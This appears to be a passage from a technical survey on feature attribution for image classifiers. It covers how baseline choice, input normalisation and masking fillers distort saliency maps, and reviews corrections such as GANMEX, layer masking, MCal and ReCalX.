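| Method | Reference point | Map after uniform shift | Map after patterned shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | Zero, built in | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients | Lowest pixel value in the dataset | Same | Changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | Zero | Changed | Changed |
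| Deep Taylor decomposition | PatternAttribution | Same | Same |

"Reference point" is the paper's term for a baseline. Three methods that don't use one passed the uniform test: plain gradients, Guided Backprop and PatternNet. The last two are methods for finding the input patterns that excite a network's neurons. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged.

Integrated gradients passed the uniform test when the baseline was black, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as the lowest pixel value in the dataset. They looked up this value after the shift, so the baseline moved with the data. This did not work for the checkered box, because the lowest value is a single number for the whole image. Subtracting it leaves the boxes in the difference between image and baseline, and they appeared in the map.

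Deep Taylor decomposition passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. A neuron with relevance $s$ gives its input $i$ the share

$$s_i = \frac{w_i\,(x_i - x_{0,i})}{w^\top x}\,s$$

where $x_0$ is the reference point for that neuron. Setting $x_0$ to zero yields a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another well-known method, and the share then depends on the stored pixel value. PatternAttribution instead derives the reference from how the inputs vary together with the neuron's output across the dataset. Adding the same image to every input does not alter that covariation, which is why this version passed both tests.

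In the last experiment they worked backwards from a map they wanted. They drew a cat, took it as the desired map $\hat{s}$ for one particular digit, and solved for the shift:

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f / \partial x} - x$$

Adding $m$ to the digit and multiplying by the gradient gives exactly $\hat{s}$. The shift was limited to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient-times-input, integrated gradients with both baselines, and LRP, although the shift was designed only for gradient-times-input. PatternAttribution was again unaffected.

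The evidence consists of example pictures from one small network, but for gradient-times-input the effect follows from the algebra wherever the shift and the gradient are both non-zero. A fully connected network can cancel a shift that varies across the image, such as the cat, because each first-layer neuron has its own bias. A convolutional layer applies one bias per filter across the whole image, so it can cancel a uniform shift (except near padded edges) but not a cat-shaped one. To cancel the cat in a convolutional network, the programmer would have to subtract $m$ from the input before the first layer.

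### What zero means after normalisation

Image programs routinely include such a step. Normalisation subtracts the dataset's mean colour from each pixel and usually then divides each colour channel by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Zero then represents the mean colour instead of black. Higgs and colleagues make the same point about gradient-times-input in weather and climate models, where normalisation changes the method's built-in reference from an all-zero state to the average state.

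According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, many gradient implementations use an all-zero reference, and *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2020) lists zero as the default baseline for integrated gradients, occlusion and two other methods. Suppose two laboratories use integrated gradients to explain the same photograph of a killer whale, with the same trained weights, and both have left the baseline at its default of zero. The first has built normalisation into the model, so the attribution method receives raw pixels and zero is black. The second normalises photographs when loading them, so zero is the mean colour. The first laboratory's map leaves out the black parts of the whale, and the second's leaves out whatever is close to the mean colour.

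The division also matters, and plain gradients lose their advantage here. If a program divides a channel by 0.25, a change of one unit on the new scale is a quarter of a unit on the old one, so the gradient shrinks to a quarter. Dividing the channels by different standard deviations therefore changes their relative weights in the map. Gradient-times-input is unaffected by the division because the pixel value grows by the same factor as the gradient shrinks.

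*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) sets a condition called affine scale invariance, which covers both operations. It requires that neither the zero point nor the units of a feature affect its attribution. The paper's example is temperature, which should receive the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a model adds 2 points per degree Celsius and the temperature is 20°C, gradient-times-input attributes 40 points to temperature. In Fahrenheit, the temperature is 68 degrees and each degree adds about 1.11 points, so the attribution is 75.6. If the user instead sets the baseline at the freezing point of water and converts it to 32°F, the difference from it is 36 degrees and the attribution is 40 again.

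*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that this holds in general for path methods whose path keeps its shape when the scale changes, provided that the baseline is rescaled with the input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both qualify. Affine scale invariance also helps repair the argument for the straight path. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that only the straight path satisfies symmetry. They show that it is the only path satisfying both symmetry and affine scale invariance, among paths on which no pixel reverses direction.

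### The baseline as part of the question

These proofs suggest a reply to Kindermans and colleagues. A baseline is an image, so anyone who converts the photographs to a new scale should convert the baseline too. If $x'$ becomes $x' + m$, the difference between photograph and baseline stays the same. Every blend along the path moves by $m$ and keeps its gradient, so integrated gradients returns the same map for any shift, including the cat. In the three-pixel example, black becomes $(-0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$ and the attributions return to $(0, 0, 1)$. On this view, leaving the baseline at zero in the MNIST test changed the comparison from black to white, so the map should have changed.

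Sundararajan and colleagues originally defended baselines by appealing to how people assign blame. Blaming a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the cause's absence. The researchers wanted this comparison to be neutral, with a baseline score near zero, so that readers could ignore the baseline. This convenience may be one reason baselines came to be overlooked.

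Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, take the opposite approach and deliberately use several informative baselines. They point out that even a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$ has no single correct attribution, because the general answer, $w_i(x_i - \hat{x}_i)$, depends on the baseline $\hat{x}$ the user chooses. The obvious answer, $w_i x_i$, assumes a baseline of zero.

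Mamalakis and colleagues used a network that took in a 10,512-pixel map of one year's surface air temperatures from a set of 80 climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. The network predicted the global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations, so it had to separate the warming signal from natural variation such as El Niño. Its average error was 0.068°C. It predicted 15.4°C for the 2022 map from one simulation, and the researchers explained this prediction relative to four baselines.

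| Baseline | Output for baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

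The Himalayas were among the most important regions for explaining why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century, but they hardly mattered for explaining why the Earth was not at 0°C. With the 2025 baseline, the attributions did not highlight a strong El Niño-type pattern in the 2025 map, which suggests that the network had learned to disregard it. In this experiment, the choice of baseline changed the maps far more than the choice of method did. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, which Mamalakis and colleagues suspect is because the network was small and nearly linear.

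Climate scientists can use established baselines, such as the pre-industrial period, but photographs have no equivalent. An attribution map for an image classifier involves two contrasts. Choosing "killer whale" as the output determines which class the map is about, and the baseline determines which image the photograph is compared with. Mamalakis and colleagues think a single uninformative baseline should be enough for classifiers because the classes already supply the contrast, but this accounts only for the contrast between classes. The black parts of the whale are missing from the map because of the baseline.

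### A baseline from a rival class

Shih and colleagues give another reason why one neutral baseline may not be enough. To find out why a model answered "apple" and not "orange", one could explain the difference between the two class scores. This doesn't help much with a zero baseline, because the score for "orange" tends to stay near zero all the way from the blank image to the photograph of the apple, which leaves almost nothing to subtract. In their tests, maps with a zero baseline barely changed when they chose a different rival class.

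Their method, GANMEX, uses as its baseline the closest realistic image that the model would assign to the rival class. For a rival class $c$ it looks for

$$B_c(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\bigl(\lVert x - \tilde{x}\rVert - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_c(\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the probability that an image is realistic and $S_c$ is the model's probability for the rival class. The three terms reward closeness to the photograph, realism and membership of the rival class. In practice, a generative adversarial network produces the baseline. This is a pair of networks in which one generates images and the other learns to tell them from real ones, and Shih and colleagues added the classifier under study as a judge of the class. To explain why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, the generator keeps the C-shaped part that both share, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The attributions then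 fall on the strokes that would have to change.

A quantitative comparison used pictures of objects pasted onto scenes and treated each combination of object and scene as a class. When two classes share either the object or the scene, the attribution should fall on the part that differs. The score is the average attribution in the shared area divided by the average in the area that differs, so lower is better.

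| Baseline for integrated gradients | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the rival class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the rival class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX scored best in both columns. Still, a score of 1.027 means the unchanged object received slightly more attribution per pixel than the scene that had changed. The test also favours this kind of baseline, because integrated gradients gives zero wherever the generated image matches the photograph. A low score may therefore reflect a good generator as much as a correct account of the classifier. Shih and colleagues had some evidence of this risk. When they trained the generator without the classifier, it produced similar baselines, but the maps hardly changed after they replaced the classifier's weights with random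 numbers. Including the classifier fixed this in their tests on MNIST. They add that baseline quality depends on the number of classes, the number of images per class and image size.

Averaging over many baselines also implies a contrast, though a less definite one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* observes that Shapley values explain why the output is $f(x)$ rather than the average output, and that there may be no input with that average output. For example, a classifier's average output might be 0.3 even though it gives every photograph a probability near 0 or 1.

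### Maps with no stated baseline

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can handle the shift experiments if the user chooses a baseline, states it and converts it with the data. This doesn't work for gradient-times-input or LRP in their standard forms, which have no baseline setting to convert. LRP is the harder case because its reference differs from neuron to neuron, so there is no single image to show a reader. Choosing an LRP propagation rule amounts to choosing the reference. In the three-variable forecasting test by Higgs and colleagues, two LRP rules correlated with gradient-times-input at 0.95 and a third at only 0.68.

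The reply also assumes that the reader knows what the comparison was. Mamalakis and colleagues found that geoscience papers typically do not discuss the baseline, and Shih and colleagues describe baseline selection as an afterthought in attribution research generally. In July 2026 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* was still proposing a ten-item checklist to get authors to report such assumptions, and a month later Higgs and colleagues recommended reporting the baseline with every attribution. Kindermans and colleagues were most worried about sound and text. A misleading pattern in the explanation of a recording could easily pass for a finding, whereas anyone would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit.

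A reader can't work out an unreported baseline from the map. With integrated gradients, completeness gives only the baseline's score. In the three-pixel example, a total attribution of 1 means that the baseline scored 3. Black scores 3, but so do $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(1/3, 0, 1)$, and the last of these would give the first pixel an attribution of 1 and the third none. If the author has also rescaled the map's colours for display, the reader can't recover even the total.

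## How models respond to masked images

Masking part of a photograph adds new evidence as well as removing some. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal explain that if a region is filled with plain green, a classifier may treat it as grass and assign a higher probability to animals often seen on grass, such as giraffes. They call this introduced evidence and note that blur, noise and cropping also introduce it. In the flood-mapping study, low filler values can look like water.

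Suppose covering the sky with a filler, such as a green square, raises the probability of "giraffe" from 0.6 to 0.7. Occlusion subtracts the new probability from the original and gives the sky an attribution of −0.1, as if the sky were evidence against "giraffe". An attribution map has no separate entry for the filler's effect, so the method assigns that effect to the pixels the filler covered.

A network can also use the outline of a mask as evidence. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) split the effect of a mask into three parts: the lost content, the colour that replaces it and the shape of the mask. When they covered prairie grouse with black, the network often predicted "black grouse", which makes the covered bird look more important than it was. A black mask in the shape of sunglasses makes the covered sunglasses look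 less important than they were, because the network can still recognise them from the outline.

### How the filler's effect gets into the scores

A classifier with two classes might give an image a score of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "crossword puzzle", which the softmax converts to a probability of 0.98 for "dog". If black squares scattered over the background leave the dog score at 5 but raise the crossword score to 6, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.27. A method that measures changes in probability then divides this fall of 0.71 among background squares that the model never used to recognise the dog. Measuring changes in the dog score would avoid this error, but the edges of the squares can change that score too.

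With LIME, the algebra is simple if each filled region has its own separate effect. Let $w_s$ be what the content of region $s$ adds to the output, and let $e_s$ be the amount by which the filler in that region lowers it. With $z_s = 1$ for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one,

$$f = b + \sum_s w_s z_s - \sum_s e_s (1 - z_s) = \Bigl(b - \sum_s e_s\Bigr) + \sum_s (w_s + e_s)\, z_s$$

The linear fit returns $w_s + e_s$. If the filler does the same harm everywhere, every attribution rises by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. But a grey square stands out more against a white wall than against a grey road, so the wall may outrank the road because of the contrast alone. A crossword pattern is a worse problem, because many squares create it together and no single region is responsible. The linear fit spreads the pattern's effect over the map in a way that depends on which random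 sets of regions the program drew.

### What happens when patches go missing

Jain and colleagues measured these responses on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. They cut each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the patches in three orders: at random, most salient first and least salient first. For both networks, they used a saliency map from a ResNet-50 to rank the patches by salience. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 and left them out of the input for ViT-S, which a transformer allows.

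In one example, ResNet-50 classified a partly blacked-out photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. ViT-S classified it as "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug".

Across the whole collection, ResNet-50's predictions also drifted towards a few classes unrelated to the photographs, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton, when half of each image was removed at random. Jain and colleagues tracked this drift with the entropy of the predicted classes, which is zero if every image gets the same answer and about 6.9 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) if the answers are spread evenly over 1,000 classes. As more patches turned black, the entropy fell steeply for ResNet-50, while ViT-S's predictions stayed almost evenly spread.

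ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. This is better evidence of bias than the result for random order, because removing unimportant background should have little effect. But the order is only a rough guide to importance, because it comes from a saliency map.

A model's new answer can still be sensible, such as "sea slug" for a partly hidden flatworm. The study therefore measured how close each new answer was to the original in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. With a quarter of the image blacked out, ResNet-50's new answers were already largely unrelated to its original answers. ViT-S's new answers were still related to its original answers, so it was still using the visible patches.

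Filling the patches with the mean colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results to filling them with black. Blurring them instead reduced the bias but removed less evidence, and people could still roughly recognise many of the fully blurred photographs. The pattern also held for ResNet-18, Inception v3, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes.

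In another test, Jain and colleagues masked the people in 21,634 photographs and had networks identify the other objects present. Blacking out the people changed ResNet-50's predictions more than dropping them from the input changed ViT-S's. Some change might be reasonable, because a person is a clue that a tennis racket may be nearby. But both networks lost the same people, so the lost content probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

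### LIME maps from eight fill colours

Jain and colleagues then examined what this does to attribution maps. They ran LIME with 1,000 altered images per photograph and repeated it with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they took the highest-ranked patches in the two maps and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. For example, two top-20 lists that share 10 patches contain 30 different patches, so they score 10/30, or 0.33.

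For ResNet-50, maps made with different fill colours agreed barely more than random maps would. Changing the colour changes what each patch is compared with, which could explain some of the disagreement but is unlikely to explain this much. Someone who asks which patches support "flatworm" would not expect red and blue filler to produce unrelated maps. The ViT-S maps agreed perfectly, but only because patches were dropped instead of filled with a colour.

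An ablation test gave a less clear result. The test removes a map's highest-ranked patches from the image and counts how many predictions stay the same, on the reasoning that a good map should highlight the patches the model relies on. For each network, the study compared four maps: the network's own LIME map, one from a network of the same design with a different random start, one from the other kind of network, and a random one. For ResNet-50, all four maps changed the predictions at about the same rate. For ViT-S, its own map changed the most predictions, followed by the map from the other ViT-S, while the ResNet and random maps had little effect.

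The test of ResNet-50's LIME maps also blacks out patches, which can change a prediction wherever the patches are, so the tie with random maps does not prove that the LIME maps are equally bad. Jain and colleagues attribute the tie mainly to this effect. The disagreement between maps made with different masking colours is stronger evidence against them, because measuring it requires no further masking.

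### RISE maps with different fill images

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, found that RISE maps also depend on the fill image. They explained ResNet-50's predictions using five fill images: black, mid-grey, white, the colour that becomes zero after the network's preprocessing, and a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. On a photograph with several people, the number of people highlighted changed with the fill image. On a photograph of a bird, the map highlighted the left wing with one fill image and the feet with another.

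RISE draws its masks at random, so two runs can produce different maps even with the same filler. To rule this out, Brunke and colleagues ran each case with three independent sets of masks and kept only photographs where the three maps were nearly the same. With the usual grid and half of the cells visible, only 389 of 1,000 photographs passed, even though each run used 32,768 masks, about four times the usual number. For a photograph of several goldfish, they explain that a random half of the image nearly always contains at least one fish, so the score stays high for almost every mask and there is little difference to average. Showing only a tenth of the image at a time made the maps agree.

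The comparison of fillers consists of four example photographs, so it can't show how often different fillers give different results, but it does undermine a common way of choosing one. Users often accept a fill image as neutral if the model gives it a probability near zero for the class in question. In the cases that Brunke and colleagues plotted, both the blurred copy and the preprocessing colour met this condition, yet switching between them could reverse which of two maps scored better on a removal test. A score near zero for the complete fill image is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to a photograph with pieces of that image in it.

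*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) applies a stricter check of neutrality. It explains a vision transformer's output for a picture of a dog and a cat by replacing each patch with its own average colour. The photograph scored 8.14 for "basenji" and 7.59 for "Siamese cat", and the filler favoured neither class by more than 0.01. The check used a single image, and a filler that is neutral between a dog and a cat could still suggest a third class, such as a mosaic.

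### A measure of missingness bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, express the drift between classes as one number. Let $p_c$ be the fraction of unmasked images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the fraction of masked images. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$B = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

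It is zero when the fractions match. Suppose that a model labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", and that masking changes this to 10% and 90%. Then

$$B = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

If the unmasked predictions are spread evenly over $K$ classes, $B$ equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy of the masked predictions. ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so for that dataset $B$ is nearly the same measure as the entropy loss that Jain and colleagues plotted.

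Because $B$ uses only totals, it can miss errors that cancel out. If masking swapped the labels "tumour" and "healthy" on every scan, each label would still apply to half of the scans, and $B$ would be zero even though every prediction had changed.

### When a changed prediction is not an error

The measure can also count correct behaviour as bias. A model should become less confident that a scan shows a tumour when the mask hides the evidence for it. Suppose that 60% of scans are healthy, the model is always right on complete scans, and the mask hides everything. The model can then do no better than give "healthy" a probability of 0.6 each time. But $B$ counts only the top class, which is now "healthy" for every scan, so $B$ is $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51 nats. This ideal model would appear more biased than the one in the previous example.

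Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, offer a way to separate the legitimate change from the error. Their theorem concerns how much a model's average error, measured by cross-entropy, improves when it receives the regions in $S$ and not a fully masked image. This improvement is

$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S)$$

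The first term is the distance between the true class frequencies $P_Y$ and the model's output on a fully masked image, $f_\emptyset$. It is zero if the model outputs those frequencies, as in the 60% example. The second term is the information that the output on the partly masked image, $f_S$, carries about the true class $Y$. Hiding a tumour should reduce it. The last term is the calibration error, which is zero if the model's probabilities match how often it is right, for example 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. Confidently labelling a masked flatworm "crossword puzzle" adds to this error.

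The second term measures both the loss of content and the effect of the filler on the network. Black squares can stop a convolutional network from using the patches that remain visible, which also lowers $I(f_S; Y)$. Hiding the same patches with different fillers isolates the filler's effect, because the lost content is the same each time and any difference in the result must come from the filler.

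### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A vision transformer can process a masked image without pixel filler. It turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers do not need a complete grid of tokens, so the program can delete the hidden patches' tokens and pass on the rest with their positions unchanged.

Part of the advantage that Jain and colleagues found comes from the transformer itself. Even when they blacked out patches for both models, ViT-S showed less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when they dropped its tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise gives examples in which transformers classified images correctly after losing tokens, while ResNet-50 misclassified the masked versions. Switching to a transformer does not help someone who has to explain a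 ResNet, because they would then be explaining a different model.

Deletion is also coarse, because it can remove a patch's token but cannot fade the patch gradually. Superpixel borders cut across patches, so Jain and colleagues dropped every token that a superpixel touched, which hid somewhat more of the image than they intended.

The result was less favourable on medical images. Sridhar and colleagues modified a vision transformer to exclude the hidden patches from its attention layers, and on one of three imaging datasets this lowered $B$ only from 0.170 to 0.150. Some of the remaining 0.150 may be the proper response to lost evidence, since $B$ measures that response and bias together.

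Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, allow a more direct test because they can also run on text alone. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs to Qwen3-VL-4B. They removed the whole image in six ways and measured how far the answer probabilities diverged from those in a run without any image. If removal worked perfectly, the divergence would be zero.

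| How the image was removed | Divergence from the text-only answer (nats) |
|---|---|
| Attention masking | 0.37 |
| Average image token | 1.38 |
| Padding token | 1.45 |
| Black image | 2.72 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 |
| Grey image | 3.27 |

If the text-only run gave "yes" and "no" equal probability, a divergence of 2.72 would mean that the black image raised the probability of one answer to about 0.999. This is probably sensible, because "Is there a dog in the picture?" has a clear answer when the picture is black but not when there is no picture. Attention masking, which makes the model ignore the image tokens, came closest to removing the image entirely. Its divergence was not zero, possibly because the markers around the image stay in the prompt.

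The choice of method mattered less for the study's final measure, a score for how strongly each answer follows the text rather than the image. All six methods ranked the 100 questions in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.947 between attention masking and the others. But the scores themselves differed, averaging +0.181 for wrong answers with attention masking and −0.148 with black. These rankings compare whole questions, so they don't show whether the six methods would agree on which part of a picture matters.

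### Training with masked images

A convolutional network can learn to handle black squares if they appear in its training images. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random. The retrained network changed its predictions far less often when patches disappeared, and in the ablation test its LIME maps now beat the random ones. Retraining ViT-S with dropped tokens made little difference, which suggests that the original ViT-S already handled missing tokens well.

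Retraining took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. The larger drawback is that it produces a different network. A map of the retrained ResNet-50 shows what that network uses, but the original may use something else. The same drawback applies when researchers retrain networks to test attribution maps.

Some networks have already had some training on masked images, because common recipes for training image classifiers paste grey patches over the pictures to improve accuracy. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained in this way coped much better with masked patches. Grey may therefore be a reasonable filler for that network but a poor one for a ResNet-50 trained without the patches. For classes such as sunglasses and megalith, however, the network still appeared to use the outline of the masked area. Outlines are harder to cover in training than colours because there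 are so many possible outlines.

### Masking inside a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi also developed a method for existing convolutional networks that needs no retraining. Layer masking carries the mask along with the image and applies it again at every layer:

1. Set the hidden positions to zero.
2. Fill a narrow band along the edge of the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible values. The band is as wide as the layer's filter, so the filter does not meet a sharp edge.
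3. Run the layer as usual.
4. Update the mask. An output position counts as visible if its filter covered at least one visible input.
5. Repeat for the next layer. Where the network averages over the whole image near its end, average only over the visible positions.

The second step still uses filler, but the filler continues the surrounding values smoothly and contains no information from the hidden area. When the band contained zeros instead, the network responded strongly along the edge of the hole.

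They tested the method on ResNet-50 by removing 16×16-pixel patches until none remained. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the removal, from the complete image to the empty one. The last column gives the average entropy of the predicted classes.

| Method | Accuracy, random patches first | Accuracy, most salient first | Accuracy, least salient first | Entropy, random patches first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
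| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 | 2.57 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 | 3.29 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 | 5.65 |

Removing the most important patches first should do more damage than removing random ones. With black or grey filler it did less, because randomly scattered squares look like a maze or crossword, while the important patches tend to lie together. Layer masking restored the expected order. The same patches are hidden within each column, so the rise from 0.181 to 0.577 cannot come from lost content, and the black filler itself therefore caused much of the damage done by black patches.

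To test whether a mask's outline helps the network identify the hidden object, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered whole objects with masks that matched their shape exactly. They then cut each mask into quarters and swapped the diagonally opposite ones, which broke up the shape but kept the hidden area the same size. Of the three methods, layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the broken one, which is consistent with the network relying least on the outline under layer masking.

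Layer masking also improved LIME's maps. On 512 photographs cut into square patches, greying out the 20 top-ranked patches left accuracy at 0.701 when LIME had used black, 0.609 when it had used grey and 0.334 when it had used layer masking. Lower accuracy means that the network needed the patches the map ranked highest. The test used grey, which should have favoured the grey maps, so layer masking's advantage is unlikely to come from a match between method and test. The layer-masking maps also overlapped more with the outlines of the objects, but this is weaker evidence because a model may rely on the background.

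Layer masking requires access to the network's internals and a special version of each type of layer. Filling the masked region with realistic generated content avoids both requirements, but it needs a second model, which may put back what the mask removed.

### Correcting the outputs

MCal, the method that Sridhar and colleagues propose, leaves both the image and the network alone and corrects the class scores at the end. If the network gives a masked image the scores $z$, MCal replaces them with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of constants. To find these, it uses pairs of complete and masked images and minimises

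$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln \operatorname{softmax}(Wz + b)_{\hat{y}}\bigr]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the class that the network predicted for the complete image. This objective is convex, meaning that it has no false minimum in which a search could get stuck. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to fit. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet there would be about a million, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that the correction could then fit its training examples and fail on others.

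Sridhar and colleagues tested the method on medical data, including brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue. A vision transformer classified the images, and black squares covered the masked areas. The network correctly classified one complete brain scan as showing a tumour but switched to "healthy" after the mask covered irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. Because the bias grows with the hidden area, the researchers fitted a separate correction for each masking rate from 0/16 to 15/16 of the image.

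On the imaging dataset where attention masking lowered $B$ from 0.170 to 0.150, MCal lowered it to 0.009. MCal often did better than retraining, but retraining did best on the brain scans, with a $B$ of 0.0007. A single correction for all masking rates usually did worse than retraining. The corrected network was about as accurate as the original or better at every masking rate. This supports the view that some of the original errors were avoidable, since the scores must have contained information that the uncorrected predictions did not use.

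However, MCal's training objective may conflict with attribution. An attribution method measures how the prediction changes when a region is removed, and MCal learns to undo such changes. MCal receives only the scores from the masked image, so it cannot simply restore the original prediction. It can only estimate how often images with those scores had each prediction before masking, but this estimate can still hide a real effect of removing the region.

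Suppose that covering a tumour lowers the predicted probability of a tumour from 0.95 to 0.05, so occlusion gives the region an attribution of 0.90. Suppose also that, among the masked scans with similar scores used to fit MCal, the network had predicted a tumour for 60% before masking. MCal would then raise the 0.05 to about 0.60, and the attribution would fall to 0.35. This correction removes an artifact if the black squares caused the "healthy" prediction, but it hides what the map should show if the missing tumour caused it. MCal makes the same correction in both cases because it uses only the scores and the masking rate, which don't indicate which part of the scan is missing.

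The reported improvements do not establish that the explanations got better. Sridhar and colleagues used two measures on the brain scans. Sufficiency is the confidence lost when only the top-ranked patches remain, and sensitivity is the confidence lost when those patches are hidden. Both fell after the correction, and they count both as improvements. But a correction that restores confidence on masked images in general would lower both, even if the ranking of patches were no better. Low sensitivity is also ambiguous, since hiding patches that matter should lower confidence. It would help to test random rankings on the corrected network, and to test scans in which the mask covers the whole tumour. A good correction should not restore the tumour prediction when the whole tumour is hidden.

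ReCalX, from Decker and colleagues, makes a more limited correction. It divides all the class scores by one number, the temperature, which it fits separately for different masking rates, using the true labels rather than the network's earlier predictions. Decker and colleagues found that this reduced calibration error and made explanations more stable. Dividing by the temperature never changes the order of the classes. In the crossword example, where "dog" scores 5 and "crossword puzzle" 6, a temperature of 4 raises the probability of "dog" from 0.27 to 0.44, but "crossword puzzle" still comes first. ReCalX is therefore less likely than MCal to hide a real change of answer, but it also leaves a false one in place.

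Their theoretical guarantee for individual maps is weak. With probability $1 - \delta$, the average squared difference between the actual attributions and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most twice the largest calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$. At 95% probability, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference can never exceed 4, and any attributions would satisfy the bound.

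Neither correction can recover information that the network has lost. If black squares make ResNet-50 produce the same scores for a flatworm and a giraffe, adjusting those scores cannot separate the two.

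## Filling masked regions with realistic content

Several methods fill the masked region with plausible pixels, so that the network receives something close to an ordinary photograph. Correcting the network's scores, by contrast, leaves the black or grey squares in the image. Because many replacements could fit, removing a region then means averaging the network's output over the possible ones.

The average depends on where the replacements come from. Let $x_S$ be the visible pixels, $x'$ another image from the distribution $p$ of real images, and $x'_{\bar S}$ the part of it that goes into the gap. Marginal replacement ignores the visible pixels:

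$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Conditional replacement uses only images that agree with them:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Marginal replacement copies the missing pixels from the same position in randomly chosen training images. This is easy to program, but the real fragments it combines seldom fit together. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows five such splices of one handwritten digit, none of which looks like a digit. Conditional replacement gives realistic images, but it would require many photographs that match the visible pixels exactly. No collection has them, so a second model must generate the missing pixels.

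### Prediction difference analysis

An early attempt at conditional replacement for image networks came from Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*. They assumed that a pixel depends mostly on its immediate neighbours, and that this dependence is the same everywhere in an image. A simple statistical model of small patches, a multivariate normal distribution, is then enough. The method, prediction difference analysis, slides a square of 10 by 10 pixels across the photograph. At each position it draws ten new versions of the square that fit the rest of a surrounding 14-by-14 square, and averages the classifier's probabilities to get $\bar P_c$. The square's attribution is the change in log-odds:

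$$\log_2 \frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} - \log_2 \frac{\bar P_c}{1 - \bar P_c}$$

If the probability of the class falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the square receives a score of $\log_2 9 - \log_2 1$, or about 3.2. Each pixel's score is the average over all the squares that contain it.

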